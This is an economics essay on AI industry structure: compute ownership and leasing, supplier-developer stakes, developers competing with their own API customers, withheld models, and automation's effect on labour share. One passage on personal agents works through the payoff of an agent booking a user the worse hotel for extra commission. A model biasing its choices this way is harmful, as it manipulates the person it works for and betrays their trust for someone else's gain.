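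A developer that designs its own chips still has to pay partners such as Broadcom and a manufacturer such as TSMC, so it avoids only part of Nvidia's margin. It also takes on the fixed cost of a chip programme. If the programme costs $1.5 billion a year and supplies computing at half Nvidia's price, it saves money only if the developer would otherwise spend more than $3 billion a year on Nvidia's chips. The largest developers can therefore cut costs in ways small ones can't, even though each is only trying to avoid an expensive supplier.

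### Protection against a supplier who raises terms

A developer can choose between suppliers before it signs a contract, but leaving becomes expensive once it has adapted its software and plans to one of them. The economist Oliver Williamson made this change central to his explanation of why firms integrate, most fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). If switching suppliers would cost a developer $3 billion, its current supplier can demand almost $3 billion more when the contract is renewed. A developer that expects this may invest less, insist on a long contract or buy the supplier.

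Anthropic's arrangements with SpaceX show how exposed a developer can be when it rents computing. SpaceX owns the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, one of the largest in the world, and xAI, which competes with Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed between May and October to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic normally arranges capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it might be unable to replace SpaceX's in time. SpaceX has a strong reason not to give notice lightly, because it would lose about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

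Anthropic has reduced this risk without owning much. It has spent years building software that spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes a threat from any one supplier less serious. It has also begun leasing chips and placing them in data centres that partners run, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that the company wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because all three need computing for their own AI products and might serve those first.

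Suppliers need protection too. A company that builds a gas power plant for one data centre can't easily find another buyer if the tenant later demands a lower price. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with payments that rise annually. They include promises to pay for computing whether or not Anthropic uses it, and to cover fuel costs without limit. Such long contracts provide much of the protection that Williamson expected from ownership, but they also remove much of the flexibility that makes renting attractive.

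### Control over uses that no contract foresaw

Even a long contract can't cover every event. Suppose a developer leases 100,000 chips for five years. A heatwave then forces the data centre to switch off half its machines while its owner is training a rival model. Because the lease doesn't cover whose work should stop, the owner decides.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) sets out a theory of the firm in which ownership means residual control rights, the right to decide every use of an asset that no contract has settled. An owner can expect a better bargain when something unforeseen happens, so it has more reason to invest in making the asset valuable. But a purchase takes that control away from the seller. If a developer bought its chip designer, the designer's former owners would have less reason to work on improvements, since they could no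 longer threaten to sell them elsewhere. Grossman and Hart concluded that control should go to whichever side's investment matters more, so integration is sometimes a mistake.

Contracts for AI data centres differ in how much choice of chips they leave the developer. The Ohio site that OpenAI has agreed to lease will hold only Nvidia's computing equipment, so OpenAI apparently can't install the Jalapeño chip there, however good it turns out to be. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and choose most of the chips later, so its leases give it some of the freedom an owner would have.

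Residual control over infrastructure also gives a company wider power, because during a shortage whoever controls the computing chooses which companies, researchers and public services can keep using AI. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes this as private governance, in which a company's technical and contractual decisions set conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak also points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so customers have less choice than the number of models suggests.

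### What developers own and what they rent

Google owns more of its AI infrastructure than any other frontier developer. It designs chips, runs its own data centres and rents capacity to others, including Anthropic. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest about $700 billion in capital projects in 2026. Google's parent company has also moved into power supply, agreeing in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres together.

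OpenAI's plans sound similar, but it owns much less. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. By June 2026, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) was describing a shift from building computing capacity to renting it.

In August OpenAI signed the Ohio lease. OpenAI (2026) says SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The site is meant to supply about 8 gigawatts for computing equipment, with the first 0.8 gigawatts in 2028. OpenAI will pay for each part only once it is available. Most of the site is still only planned, and construction depends on permits and financing.

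SB Energy will own the electricity supply too. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Building them alongside the data centre avoids a long wait for capacity on the regional grid, as Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains. A developer can therefore get a power plant built, and commit to paying for it, without owning it.

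Anthropic's accounts show the difference between owning and renting most clearly. The table uses figures that Global Data Center Hub took from Anthropic's stock-market filing.

| Anthropic's infrastructure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Property and equipment it bought in the first half of 2026 | $482 million |
| Fixed or minimum purchases it had agreed to by 30 June | about $265.6 billion |
| Leases it had signed by 30 June that had not yet started | about $321.4 billion |
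| Further minimum obligations it took on after June | about $245 billion |
| Its estimate for extra computing on Google's chips, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion |

The filing's measures overlap, so they can't be added together. Published totals have ranged from $542 billion to about $900 billion because they count different things. By any of these totals, Anthropic has promised to pay for hundreds of times as much infrastructure as it bought in six months. Some of it may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors put $213.8 billion in a separate category because those arrangements depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can end early.

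SpaceX's position is closer to Google's. It develops models and owns the Nvidia chips that it rents to Anthropic, so it can earn money from a competitor's success when it has more capacity than its own models need.

### Suppliers that own parts of developers

Some companies that own data centres also own stakes in AI developers. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a report on these three partnerships, using information the commission had ordered the companies to provide.

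The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to part of the developers' revenue, and sometimes rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had also promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make computing and skilled engineers harder for other developers to obtain, and make it more expensive for the partnered developers to switch cloud providers. The partnerships could also give cloud companies confidential information about developers they compete with. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

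In a 2026 filing, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might learn enough from its computing needs to inform their own competitive strategies, Forlini reports. A supplier that also competes with its customer could give that customer worse access or terms, a practice known as foreclosure.

A chip maker with a high profit margin can invest in its customers cheaply if they spend the money on chips it could not have sold to anyone else. Suppose a chip maker with a 75 per cent gross margin invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. Those chips cost $250 million to make, so the chip maker has in effect paid $250 million for $1 billion of shares. During a shortage, it could have sold the same chips to another buyer for $1 billion, so the shares cost it the full $1 billion.

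*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. This gives Anthropic another reason to grow, even if Google never votes on company decisions. Broadcom can lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent on its chips, at 9 per cent interest that is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. Each $1 billion borrowed becomes a debt of about $1.54 billion after five years.

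A small stake in a developer does little to discourage a supplier from exploiting it, because the supplier bears only a small share of the damage. Amazon, for example, has agreed to limit its stake in Anthropic to 12 per cent. If it raised Anthropic's bill by $100 million, its share of the loss would be at most $12 million, leaving it at least $88 million ahead.

OpenAI also gave Microsoft a share of its sales. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, put that share at 20 per cent under the terms in force in early 2025. Because the payment depended on sales, Microsoft could gain from OpenAI's growth even when OpenAI made a loss.

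### Whether power gathers with developers or suppliers

Nvidia's profits suggest that suppliers have done better than developers so far. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua. That profit was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for roughly the same period, and Anthropic made an operating loss.

Nvidia's position may be weakening slightly. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company forecasts a gross margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the next quarter, a fall of about three percentage points. That fall could come from higher costs as easily as from competition, and the margin would still be very high. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Several of them design their own chips, so they can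 threaten to buy less from Nvidia.

Nvidia also depends on developers' plans. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy to support the Ohio project and providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandoned the lease, no other tenant took it and SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. Nvidia would not need to guarantee its customers' rent if it had complete power over them. It also needed demand to cover its own supply commitments, which had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter.

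The AI Now Institute considers cloud companies safer than Nvidia or the developers. It argues that if computing stays scarce, cloud companies profit by controlling the supply, and that if models become more efficient, they can offer AI more cheaply and sell more of it. The second half of this argument requires demand for AI to grow faster than efficiency. If efficiency doubled but customers wanted only 50% more AI, they would need a quarter less computing, and data centre owners would have excess capacity.

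Suppliers therefore hold most of the market power, but developers have more control over what AI does. OpenAI and Anthropic decide how their models behave, which uses to forbid and, for direct sales, whom to serve. Google has both market power as a supplier and control over its own models. The chip makers, cloud companies and developers also hold shares in one another and guarantee one another's debts, so they have common interests even while they argue over prices. If profit shifted from developers to suppliers, most of it would stay within this small group.

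### Where the push to own stops

Renting is often cheaper than owning. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion a year to own, whether or not anyone uses it, and the same capacity rents for $14 billion a year, with the developer paying only for the time it uses. Owning is then cheaper only if the developer uses the centre more than about 71 per cent of the time. A cloud company can fill idle hours with other customers' work, which a single developer may find hard to do.

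A cloud company may also be able to borrow more cheaply. If it pays 5 per cent interest and a developer pays 9 per cent, the developer pays $400 million more a year in interest on each $10 billion borrowed for equipment. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom run for five years, so it can avoid keeping old machines for longer than that.

A long lease carries much the same risk as debt, because the payments continue when sales fall. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of these customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must still pay for much of its computing.

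Suppose a developer has sales of $100 billion a year, computing costs of $50 billion and other costs of $35 billion, leaving a profit of $15 billion. If sales fall by a fifth and it can cut its computing costs in proportion, it still makes $5 billion. If its computing costs are fixed, it loses $5 billion. Anthropic has been persuading business customers to commit to a fixed minimum spend over several years in return for discounts, which passes some of this risk on to them.

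Lenders can also stop the expansion. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September. Four months of data don't establish a lasting decline, and Anthropic's record share sale followed in November. But a developer that needs new loans every year may have to stop building while a richer competitor can continue.

### Who would survive a bust

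Debt can ruin individual owners and still leave the industry more concentrated, because dominant firms can absorb their rivals in a bust. Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, therefore wants regulators to act before AI has a bust like the one in railways. On this view, a fall in AI companies' value would not by itself remove the danger of concentrated power.

American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). In the early 1870s, construction spending reached nearly 5 per cent of the country's output. Many lines had borrowed against traffic they did not yet have, and the panic of 1873 cut off their credit. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how the banker J.P. Morgan's syndicate then reorganised bankrupt lines, and how seven financial groups controlled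 two-thirds of the country's railway mileage by the early 1900s.

A forced sale can give the buyer a lasting advantage. Suppose a data centre and its chips cost $10 billion to build, and a bankrupt developer sells them for $3 billion. Over five years, the buyer would have to recover $600 million a year, while a newcomer that built the same thing would have to recover $2 billion a year. A surviving developer that buys the data centre can therefore undercut newcomers and still make a profit. The companies best placed to buy would be those with large profits from other businesses, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, or creditors that could take over assets instead of repayment.

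The result would be different if the buyer did not develop AI. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares AI with the fibre-optic networks that telecoms companies overbuilt in the late 1990s, and suggests that a crash could hand cheap assets to utilities and infrastructure funds. These owners would have no model of their own to favour, and could rent computing cheaply to any developer. A crash might then make it easier for new developers to enter the market, as cheap network capacity did for internet companies in the 2000s.

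Wheeler's outcome seems more likely than Nandlall's for chips. Chips lose their value within a few years, so a buyer needs work for them immediately. Surviving developers and cloud companies would have that work, but an infrastructure fund might not. Buildings and power supplies last much longer, so a patient outside owner could profit from them. The largest technology companies might also be weaker bidders than they look now. West cites Morgan Stanley analysts who expect these companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

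## When developers compete with their own customers

A developer that has secured computing capacity has to decide how to use it. It can sell access to its model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee. Or it can build the model into a finished product, such as a programming tool, and compete with the companies that buy access.

### Selling access or making the product

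A developer that wants the highest profit uses its computing power for its own products wherever they earn more per unit of computing than outsiders would pay. Suppose the developer earns $6 by selling access to one chip for an hour. After other costs, the same hour would earn $9 in its own programming tool but only $4 in its own translation service. The developer would then make the programming tool and leave translation to its customers. As it expands the tool, it has to cut the price to attract more users, so it stops expanding when one more chip-hour would earn only $6.

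A developer that sells to a competitor earns less than the price it charges, because the sale reduces profit from its own product. If it sells chip-hours to a rival programming company for $6 each, and each one takes $2 of profit away from its own tool, it earns $4 per chip-hour. It would need at least $8 from that company to prefer it to an ordinary customer paying $6. If it had chips to spare, it would accept any price that covered its running cost and the lost $2.

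The same model can work in law, medicine and finance, so this comparison could lead a developer into many industries without any plan to take them over. It can also lead a developer to keep computing off the market altogether. Mowshowitz found a plan in Anthropic's filing to use AI to improve AI. Such research earns nothing this year, but a developer will not sell a chip-hour for $6 if it expects using that hour for research to add more than $6 to the value of its next model.

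### Why a monopolist might stay out

Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago argued in the 1950s that a monopolist gains nothing by entering its customers' market. Robert Bork popularised the argument in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978).

A developer that is the only supplier of an AI should welcome efficient customers and enter their market only if it can do their work more cheaply, or if they have market power of their own and add a second profit margin. Suppose a product sells for 100 and needs one unit of the AI plus other work that costs 30. If many companies compete to make the product, the developer can charge them 70 for the AI, which leaves them just enough to cover the other work. If it made the product itself, it would also have 70 left after spending 30 on that work. If an outside company could do the other work for 25, the developer could charge that company 75, so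 it would lose 5 by doing the work itself.

The argument assumes that the developer can charge the full 70. If competition from other models keeps the price of access at 40, while users' reluctance to change applications keeps the product's price at 100, the application companies keep 30 on each sale. The developer can earn that 30 only by selling its own application.

A single public price has a similar effect. Suppose access is worth 70 to a company that makes legal software and 15 to one that makes copyediting software. At a price of 70, the developer loses the copyediting company, and at 15, it gives most of the value to the legal company. The developer could earn more from lawyers by selling its own legal product, while still charging the copyediting company 15. But rival legal companies could also buy access at 15 and undercut the developer's product, which gives the developer a reason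 to make their access worse.

An application company may also become a threat later, since it could train its own model or switch to another developer's and take its users along. The American government argued in the late 1990s that Microsoft had acted against Netscape for a similar reason, because Netscape's browser threatened to make Windows less necessary. Suppose a developer has a 40 per cent chance of losing a business worth $2 billion in this way. If giving up $200 million in access sales cuts that chance to 20 per cent, the developer comes out $200 million ahead on average.

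A developer that runs its own application can see which answers users accept and which they correct. If this information is worth 5 per sale, the developer earns more by making the product itself, unless an outside company's costs are more than 5 per sale lower.

### When worse access for rivals pays

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells rival applications access to its model while also selling an application of its own. The developer can favour its own product without changing the price, which is a form of foreclosure. For example, it can give rivals slower answers, lower limits on document length, or later access to new features.

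The model has one developer and several identical rivals. The quality of application $i$ is

$$Q_i=\alpha q_i+(1-\alpha)e_i$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of its access to the AI, from 0 to 1, $e_i$ is the company's own work on the application, and $\alpha$ is the share of quality that depends on the AI. Users weigh quality against price, with some random variation in taste. Rivals with worse access are less likely to enter the market or stay in it. The developer gives its own application better access than its rivals' when

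$$\alpha\, m\, s_U\big[(1-s_U)+s\big] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q_i}$$

The left side is the developer's gain from the users it attracts, where $m$ is the developer's profit on each sale of its own application, $s_U$ is that application's market share and $s$ is each rival's share. The right side is the access fees the developer loses when rivals leave. Each rival pays a fee $p$ and is in the market with probability $\rho$, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which that probability rises when access improves by 1 per cent.

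Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.75, $m$ is 0.5, and $\rho$ and $\eta$ are both 0.5. The developer has 40 per cent of the market, six rivals have 10 per cent each, and the fee is 0.15. With a cost of service chosen for the example (0.12 in Besanson's units), the developer gives its own application access of quality 0.75 and its rivals 0.5. The left side is then 0.105 and the right side 0.075. If rivals leave more readily, so that $\eta$ is 0.8, and market shares stay the same, the developer raises their access to about 0.65. The gap in quality disappears once $\eta$ is a little above 1.

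Most of the gain in this example comes from improving the developer's own application, which accounts for 0.6 inside the square brackets. Only 0.1 comes from users the developer wins back by making rival applications worse. A gap in service can therefore result mainly from a developer trying to make a good product.

The model probably overstates the incentive to discriminate, because rivals in it pay a fixed fee however much they sell, while real developers mostly charge by use. If a developer earns $10 from a user of its own application and $8 in access charges from a user of a rival's, it gains only $2 when a user switches from the rival's application to its own.

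The larger limitation is that Besanson's model assumes a single supplier, although Besanson counts three major developers selling to businesses. Besanson uses $\eta$ to represent both rivals that close down and rivals that change supplier. Some companies can change supplier easily because their software sends each request to whichever AI model suits it. Besanson's model fits best where a product depends on the features of one particular AI model.

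Besanson also estimates that discrimination might cost society between $35 billion and $95 billion a year, with a central estimate of $66 billion. Besanson multiplies the number of users by an assumed loss for each one, but nobody has systematically measured whether developers discriminate in the way this assumes. Some of the arithmetic is also doubtful. Google accounts for $45 billion of the total, but the stated loss of $12 for each of its five billion users would come to $60 billion. Besanson puts the gap in access quality at 0.27 for Google, but with the listed values the formula gives at most about 0.08, even before subtracting lost fees. The condition is useful for thinking about incentives, but the estimates should carry little weight.

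Besanson suggests measuring discrimination by sending identical requests through a developer's own application and through its API, then comparing speed, errors and limits over several months. Without such tests, it is hard to tell favouritism from a shortage of computing. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, software developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected the company of moving computing to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a temporary shortage or a change in users' requests could have looked the same from outside.

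### When a developer and an application company merge

Xu and colleagues also model a merger between a developer and the company that adapts its model for users. The merged company no longer charges itself for access, so it does more work on the application. But in the main version of the analysis, it must keep using its own model even after a rival releases one that would be cheaper to adapt.

The merger's effect again depends on how much the application company learns that is useful only with one model. The merger benefits both the merging companies and users if the company learns a lot of this, but it can hurt both if the company learns little, because being able to change models was worth more than avoiding the access fee.

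In between, a merger can benefit the companies but harm users, and the owners would agree to it simply for the profit. In an illustrative example from Xu and colleagues, access initially costs the application company half its revenue. If the strength of learning is 0.15 on their scale, their formulas imply that a merger raises the two companies' joint profit by about 6 per cent and lowers users' benefit by about 10 per cent.

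Xu and colleagues mention one real acquisition, Databricks' 2023 purchase of MosaicML, which added model training to a business that manages companies' data. Databricks said it wanted to help businesses build AI applications. The purchase is not evidence that Databricks shut out other models. In an extension of their analysis, Xu and colleagues let the merged company use a rival's model for some of its work. The company does so whenever this earns it more, and users are better off than they would be without that option.

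Microsoft has behaved much like this. It has a stake in OpenAI, but by March 2026 it had also built Anthropic's Claude into its Copilot office assistant. Besanson attributes the change to competition and pressure from European regulators.

Besanson's economic model has one developer and many applications, so it can't show customers switching to another AI model. Xu and colleagues' has two developers but only one application company, so it can't show a developer shutting out rival applications. A real developer that bought one of several application companies could both worsen access for the others and tie the one it bought to an AI model that had fallen behind.

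### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to the programming start-up Windsurf, the clearest case of a developer restricting a customer's access. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing capacity, which Anthropic was working to expand.

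The shortage alone does not explain the decision. Windsurf offered to pay for the full capacity it needed and Anthropic refused, according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. American Bazaar reported that other programming tools, including Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models on the day they came out, while Windsurf did not. But a developer short of capacity has to choose between customers, and one about to join a competitor was an obvious choice to drop. Anthropic said it was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships".

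Anthropic had also launched its own programming tool, Claude Code, the month before. There is no evidence that it restricted Windsurf to help Claude Code, and it kept supplying other companies that competed with the tool. Its stated reason is closer to fear of a future rival than to protecting Claude Code.

Anthropic cut off its customer Windsurf over a takeover that never happened. Windsurf lost much of its access to Claude, but not all of it. It soon found other companies to supply the older Claude models, and its users could still reach Claude Sonnet 4 by connecting their own Anthropic accounts.

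### Developers' own products

Competition between developers and their customers is most advanced in programming. Besanson reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year and writing about 4 per cent of the public code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Several companies with competing products pay Anthropic for the model those products run on.

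Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from "time to time"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told application companies it may enter "select categories" of their market, which European start-ups had long feared. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information's reporting, describes how the design software company Canva found an Anthropic product competing with its core features. Developers also sell assistants for general office work. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork runs on Anthropic's technology, so in this market Anthropic supplies one of its largest potential competitors.

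AI developers usually need a partner to move into an industry outside software. Google's parent company owns Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could bring it nearly $3 billion if the research succeeds. The drug companies have laboratories, trial data and experience with regulators that would cost an AI company a great deal to reproduce. This fits the Chicago argument, since a company does better to share the work with an efficient partner than to do it badly alone. Anthropic has also reportedly begun work on drug research.

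OpenAI moved into hardware in May 2025, when it agreed to buy io, a start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. It said it wanted to develop a new family of products. A successful device would let OpenAI reach users without relying on phones that run Apple's or Google's software.

### Models that developers keep back

A developer can favour itself more strongly by keeping its best model off the market. Google DeepMind did this for a time with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including possible drugs. In May 2024 it published a paper about the model without the code, and offered a free web service that barred commercial use. It said it was balancing scientists' access against the commercial work of its sister company, Isomorphic. After researchers protested, it released the code that November and made the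 weights available for academic use. By then other groups had begun to publish similar models, so Isomorphic's advantage from secrecy did not last long.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave safety as its reason, since the model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Besanson points out that the partners included Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic promised a wider release once it had suitable safeguards. These facts support the stated reason, because a company using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors would be unlikely to give them the model first.

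A safety measure adopted in good faith can still favour the developer. 龙 reports that the American government pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some models in stages, approving customers one by one. Anthropic also deliberately weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks, but developers need not apply such limits in their own applications. A security company that buys access might therefore compete against the developer's own product with a weaker version of the same model, even if nobody at the developer intended that.

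Developers also want to prevent distillation. Anthropic has warned that a distilled copy may keep dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, so keeping a model private can protect both safety and profit. According to 龙, some investors have told start-ups that Anthropic may eventually reserve its most advanced technology for its own applications, though the company has not announced this.

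Besanson argues that the advantage from a withheld model lasts as long as the developer withholds it. That is true if there is only one developer, but with three near the frontier, another can release a model of similar ability and win the customers the first one turned away. Withholding gives lasting power if one developer gets well ahead of the rest, or if all of them withhold their best models at once.

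### Personal agents as a gateway

Developers can also come between other companies and their customers. A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, such as comparing insurance policies or booking a restaurant. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all released easy-to-use personal agents since the middle of the year. Colville argues that these companies want people to shop, travel, read news and deal with government through one agent instead of dozens of websites and apps.

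A hotel or shop would then depend on the agent's developer to reach its own customers. The developer could charge it a commission or favour businesses that paid for advertising. It could also use what it knows about each person to help sellers charge higher prices to people who will pay them. Colville adds a political danger, because the same agent would choose which news people see and could control their access to essential services.

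The developer's incentive to bias an agent depends on whether users notice. Suppose an agent can book either of two suitable hotels, and the one the traveller would like less pays $20 more in commission. The traveller's future business is worth $100 to the developer. If the worse booking raises the chance that the traveller leaves by 10 percentage points, the developer loses $10 of future business on average and still gains $10 overall. If it raises the chance by 30 points, the developer loses $30 of future business on average and is $10 worse off. In Besanson's analysis of agents, bias also grows when users are inattentive and when outsiders can't easily check how the agent chose.

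Colville sees easy switching as the main protection and worries that large technology companies will make it difficult. By Colville's count, Google's assistant is connected to 29 of the company's products and Microsoft's to 18. An assistant that can already read someone's email, calendar and documents is more useful than a newcomer that needs permission to access each of them. Apple, Google and Microsoft also control the operating systems that a rival's agent would have to run on. For agents, control of the device and the user's accounts may therefore matter more than having the best model. These products are only months old, so Colville's argument is about what a dominant agent could do and doesn't yet show that one has done it.

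### What protects the customers

Application companies can buy from several developers. Cursor, for example, combines models from different suppliers, so a developer that worsened its access would lose some of Cursor's business to the others. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the cost of AI models reduced the gross margin of Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June 2026. Every $100 of sales then cost Harvey about $150 to supply. Its margin became positive again after it built its own model on the open-weight Kimi K3. A monopolist could have kept charging Harvey those prices for as long as Harvey could pay.

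Leading models seem to have lost some market share. Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, reports that their share of the text processed by AI models fell from 53 per cent in August to around 45 per cent by early October, and that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 per cent. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, advises developers to respond by controlling the product that people use. Competition between models keeps access cheap for application companies, but it also makes selling access less profitable, which gives developers a stronger reason to enter those companies' markets.

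Specialist companies have some defences when developers compete with them. Beliūnas (2026), in *Build Where AI Labs Can’t Follow*, expects developers to take a large share of the application market but thinks that companies such as Harvey and OpenEvidence, which serves doctors, can hold out because they handle long, regulated tasks and keep their customers' records. A developer whose model drafts good contracts would still have to persuade a law firm to move years of files and approve a new supplier. Investors seem to agree that independent companies can survive, even in programming, where developers compete hardest. Parekh (2026), in *‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158*, reports that Cognition, the maker of Devin, raised money in September at a valuation of $48 billion, nearly double its value in May. That valuation doesn't show that Cognition is profitable,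 and the company may still depend on developers for some of its models.

A developer that cuts off a competitor also risks losing business from its other customers. Suppose it earns $8 billion a year in profit from selling access and $2 billion from its own products. Cutting off one competitor would add $100 million to its profit from those products, but would frighten other customers into moving 2 per cent of their business elsewhere. That would cost $160 million, so the developer does better to keep supplying the competitor. If it instead earned $2 billion from access and $8 billion from its own products, the same reaction would cost only $40 million, and cutting off the competitor would be profitable.

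## What ownership of AI means when it replaces workers

When an employer replaces a clerk with AI, it stops paying a wage and pays for software instead. The saving goes to its shareholders or customers, and the payment for AI goes to the developer and the companies that own the chips and data centres. If enough employers do this, workers receive a smaller share of national income, known as the labour share, and owners of capital receive more. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) put the American labour share at around 60 per cent and report that it has stayed remarkably stable for over a century.

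Replacement also weakens the bargaining position of workers who keep their jobs. An employer has little reason to pay someone more than the price of AI that does the same work equally well.

### How capital's share can rise or fall

Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as machines, buildings and data centres. Adding more of it does not automatically give its owners a larger share of income. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel give the example of hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). When there aren't enough hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands become more valuable.

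The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and machines when their relative cost changes. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms then use 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour, so $\sigma$ is 2.

Economists often assume that this elasticity is constant, so that capital $K$ and labour $L$ produce output

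$$Y=\left[aK^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ sets how important capital is at the start. If capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, then

$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{labour's income}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so that the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and the amount of capital then grows a hundredfold relative to labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, $\rho$ is 1/2 and the ratio rises tenfold (the square root of 100) to 5, so capital's share of income is about 83 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.005, so capital's share is about 0.5 per cent.

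| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after hundredfold growth | Output per worker | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 times as high | unchanged |

Workers earn more with an elasticity of 2 than with 0.5, even though they receive only 17 per cent of income instead of nearly all of it. A falling labour share can therefore leave workers richer, but owners gain much more, so workers lose relative economic weight.

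Most past estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that machines have not substituted easily for labour in the American economy. AI might change this because it can supply the labour that a machine needs. A haulage company that buys more ordinary lorries has to hire more drivers, which pushes up drivers' pay. If the lorries drive themselves, and AI and robots also handle repairs and bookings, the company can keep expanding without hiring anyone.

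The table covers the case where capital accumulates while the technology stays the same. If AI keeps taking over tasks that only people could do before, wages can also fall. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation, based on work by Korinek and Suh, in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete.

### Whether capital could take everything

Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to approach 100 per cent once robots and computers can do all the work. Albrecht accepts that the share may rise but thinks they conclude too quickly that it will rise that far. Labour's share reaches zero only if human labour becomes worthless in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing faster only if one more machine always earns enough to be worth building.

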